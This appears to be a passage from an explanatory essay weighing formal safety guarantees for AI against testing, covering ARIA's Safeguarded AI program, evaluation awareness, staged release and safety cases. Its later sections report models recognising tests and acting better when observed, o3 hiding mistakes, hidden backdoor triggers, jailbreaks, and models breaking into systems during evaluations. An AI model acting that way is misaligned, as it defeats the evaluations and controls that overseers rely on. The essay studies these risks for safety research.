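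Biology is much harder to model than a landing. In 2022, one of the most advanced simulations covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Even with perfect equations, a simulation would need accurate starting data. Researchers at Google spent years mapping about a millionth of a human brain, and the map took up 1.4 petabytes. Society may be even harder to model, because whether a chatbot's answer spreads misinformation depends on who repeats it and where. Even a genuine photograph can mislead people if it has the wrong caption.

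Ammann replies that a model doesn't have to be exact as long as it includes everything that might happen, like a car model that assumes only the weakest braking. A computer could check a virus design without simulating a whole body. It could examine whether any protein the virus makes could help it enter a human cell, and not make the DNA if so. This rule would also block some useful gene therapies. Omohundro suggests a simpler rule, that the machine make only sequences on a list drawn up by a biosafety board.

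Omohundro's list would be fairly easy to enforce, but the board's biologists would have to decide what belongs on it, and they would rely on experiments and experience. Ammann's rule requires an accurate model of how proteins interact with cells. It also covers only one kind of harm, so it would allow a virus that destroys wheat.

Critics also object that a proof about a design does not show that a particular machine follows the design, or that nobody has altered the machine. Ammann answers that cryptographic signatures can tie a proof to a specific system, but accepts that people would still need to trust the hardware.

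Dalrymple and colleagues propose models of human behavior that allow for a range of possible responses. But a person might do almost anything with an answer. Suppose someone asks a chatbot how to sharpen a kitchen knife. If the model allows every possible use of a sharp knife, no useful answer is provably harmless, so the gatekeeper will reject them all. Leaving out the violent uses would make the guarantee depend on someone's judgment that they are unlikely.

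Dalrymple and colleagues argue that if AI can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to endanger humanity, then the world must be predictable enough to model. But an AI could carry out a harmful plan with only a rough model of the world by adjusting as it went along, whereas a guarantee has to cover everything relevant that could go wrong. They are more convincing when they say that every approach to safety depends on assumptions about the world, and that it helps to write them down.

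Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who has given a talk arguing that formal verification is overrated, attended the workshop where the 2024 paper was drafted. He turned down an offer to co-author it because he did not believe its main claims. He wants formal tools to be used alongside current methods, and thinks that promising more is unrealistic. He complains that advocates discuss simple, closed systems when they argue that guarantees are feasible, and general-purpose AI when they argue that guarantees are necessary. He also says that monitoring a system for surprises is an excellent idea, but would be pointless if people had a guarantee.

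His point about monitoring is the weaker of these objections, because a guarantee holds only while its assumptions do, and a runtime monitor can check for signs that they have failed. But a monitor cannot reverse some harms, such as the release of a virus from a laboratory.

Ammann largely concedes his point about closed systems. She does not think the approach is promising for making chatbots safe, because natural language is too open, and she does not present it as a complete answer to the risks of AI. She would use it for power grids, supply chains and secure software, hoping that many narrow applications would add up to broad protection. That is a reasonable research program, but it leaves out much of the open-ended work that general-purpose AI can do.

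### What ARIA has built

The British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has committed £59 million to these ideas through a program called Safeguarded AI. Dalrymple launched the program, which has run since mid-2024. According to Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the program's revised plan of May 2026, ARIA originally wanted to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees. It hoped this would build agreement that people should deploy powerful AI only through gatekeepers.

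The program's three parts were mathematical tools, machine learning and applications. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) reports that nine British teams received funding for the applications part. For the machine learning part, ARIA (2025) offered grants to up to five teams to prepare full proposals for a general-purpose system. One nonprofit would then have received £18 million to build it.

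ARIA canceled the machine-learning part of the program before choosing a winner and put the £18 million into the mathematical tools instead. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that commercial AI had improved faster than he expected, which meant that many of the abilities the program needed would probably arrive soon anyway. He also says he would probably have selected none of the teams.

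ARIA then dropped a planned second round of applications to physical systems and concentrated on cybersecurity. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* explains that rapid progress had disproved the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available. A gatekeeper cannot protect people from a model that someone runs without one. Ammann adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The program therefore now aims to make society more resilient to AI, starting with more secure software.

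Most of the results so far are groundwork. ARIA funded 22 theory projects to produce a single, dissertation-length definition of languages for world models, specifications and proofs. By August 2026, it listed seven as closed and 15 as active. ARIA says it is building and testing its software toolkit. One application team has interviewed more than 80 people who work in drug supply chains, built mathematical models of the processes, and started working with companies to develop products. ARIA lists no AI system that already runs a supply chain, power grid or clinical trial under a quantitative guarantee.

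The cybersecurity work may provide clearer evidence. ARIA is spending £22 million on eight projects to see whether AI can help prove that production-grade software and hardware are secure. Their targets include code on millions of Android devices and systems for containing AI agents. In its latest call for proposals, ARIA asks teams to work in eight-week cycles, with a separate group attacking each system they verify. If the attackers fail to break into these systems when they would have succeeded against ordinary software, that will be useful evidence for the value of proof.

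ARIA canceled the part of the program that would have tried to build a guarantee for general-purpose AI, so its change of direction doesn't show that such guarantees are impossible.

### When a model recognizes a test

The difficulty of proof would matter less if developers could rely on tests. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that OpenAI spent months evaluating ChatGPT, yet users found ways around its safeguards within a day of release. Testers who find no dangerous inputs may be less skilled than the next attacker. A malicious developer could also give a model a hidden trigger that is cryptographically hard to detect.

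A model may also behave differently because it recognizes that it is being tested. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) asked AI models to sort 1,000 prompts and transcripts into those from tests and those from real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92. This shows that models could often recognize tests when asked, but not that they changed their behavior because of it.

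In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's o3 model not to act covertly, for example by hiding its mistakes. The rate of covert actions in their tests fell from 13 percent to 0.4 percent. But the model often wrote in its reasoning that it was being evaluated, and experiments showed that this awareness made covert actions less common. Some of the improvement might therefore disappear in real use.

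The formula for failure-free testing assumes that each situation is as likely to cause a failure in a test as in use. That assumption fails if a model behaves better when it recognizes a test. Suppose a model recognizes 90 percent of its tests and always behaves well in those. If it passes 3,000 tests, only the 300 it did not recognize are evidence of how it behaves the rest of the time. Those 300 support a claim of less than one failure in 100, while 3,000 unrecognized tests would support a claim of less than one in 1,000. If the model recognizes every test, passing them all is no evidence of how it behaves when unobserved.

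In a similar case, Volkswagen programmed diesel engines to detect official emissions tests and pollute less during them. Researchers exposed the difference by measuring emissions on ordinary roads. AI developers can also study their models in ordinary use and build tests from real conversations. But few ordinary conversations give a model an opportunity to cause a catastrophe, so good behavior in them is weak evidence of what it would do if it had that opportunity.

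A proof has an advantage over testing because it covers every input in the formal model, whether or not the AI thinks it is being tested. Both tests and gatekeepers still depend on the AI being able to act only through the channels its developers provide, but in 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into real organizations' systems during cybersecurity evaluations.

### Learning from failures of general-purpose AI

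Developers who cannot prove a model safe can still release it in stages, giving it to a small group, watching what happens and then widening access, much as airlines build up experience with a new aircraft. OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 this way in 2019, with larger versions following over about nine months. Outside auditors can test a model and examine the developer's controls, although they often depend on the developer for access. Other companies can learn from incident reports what to look for. In 2025 California passed a law requiring large developers to report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days.

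A safety case can bring this evidence together. *Safety Cases* (Clymer et al., 2024) describes four kinds of argument that developers might make. The first is that the model could not cause a catastrophe even if it tried. If it could, developers might argue that outside controls would stop it. If controls are not enough, they might argue that there is good evidence the model will behave well. Finally, they might rely on the judgment of other AI systems they have come to trust.

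A developer can make the first argument with tests alone if the tests bring out everything the model can do, but this argument becomes unavailable as models grow more capable. The second argument needs tests in which a skilled team tries to make the model defeat its controls. Verified software could strengthen those controls. A model's ability to recognize that it is being tested does the most damage to evidence that it will behave well.

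One of the conditions that helped aviation learn from failure holds very strongly for general-purpose AI: heavy use exposes even rare faults. If a model answers a billion requests a day and a fault appears once in 100 million requests, users will meet it ten times a day. Every copy of the model has the same fault, so one correction can reach them all. Developers can learn from common mistakes, such as bad legal citations or broken code, far faster than aircraft manufacturers can learn from theirs.

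It does worse on the others. Companies often replace a model within months, and retraining can change its behavior in unintended ways. A fault that appears once in 100 billion requests would take about 100 days to show up, and by then the company might already be preparing the next model. Failures are also harder to notice than an aircraft crash. A programmer may never notice a security flaw in code that an AI wrote, and a model that hides its actions leaves investigators less evidence.

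Nobody can recall an AI model once people have copied the file containing its parameters, whereas regulators can ground an aircraft type and a company can switch off a model that runs only on its own computers. Tegmark and Omohundro mention a language model whose parameters leaked within a week of Meta sharing it with academic researchers.

The size of the possible loss matters most. Bad code and bad advice can do serious damage, but people can usually survive the first few cases and correct the cause. They might not get that chance after an engineered pandemic or an AI's escape from human control. Near misses could give some warning, as they do in aviation, and the break-ins of 2026 gave investigators something to study without causing a catastrophe. But a system that behaves well until it has a real chance of success would produce few near misses.

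The first two premises of the argument for proof are therefore plausible for the worst dangers. They explain why we would want a guarantee, but they don't make the third premise true. Where developers have neither a proof nor another good reason to expect safety, the National Research Council's advice to simplify the system or not build it still applies.
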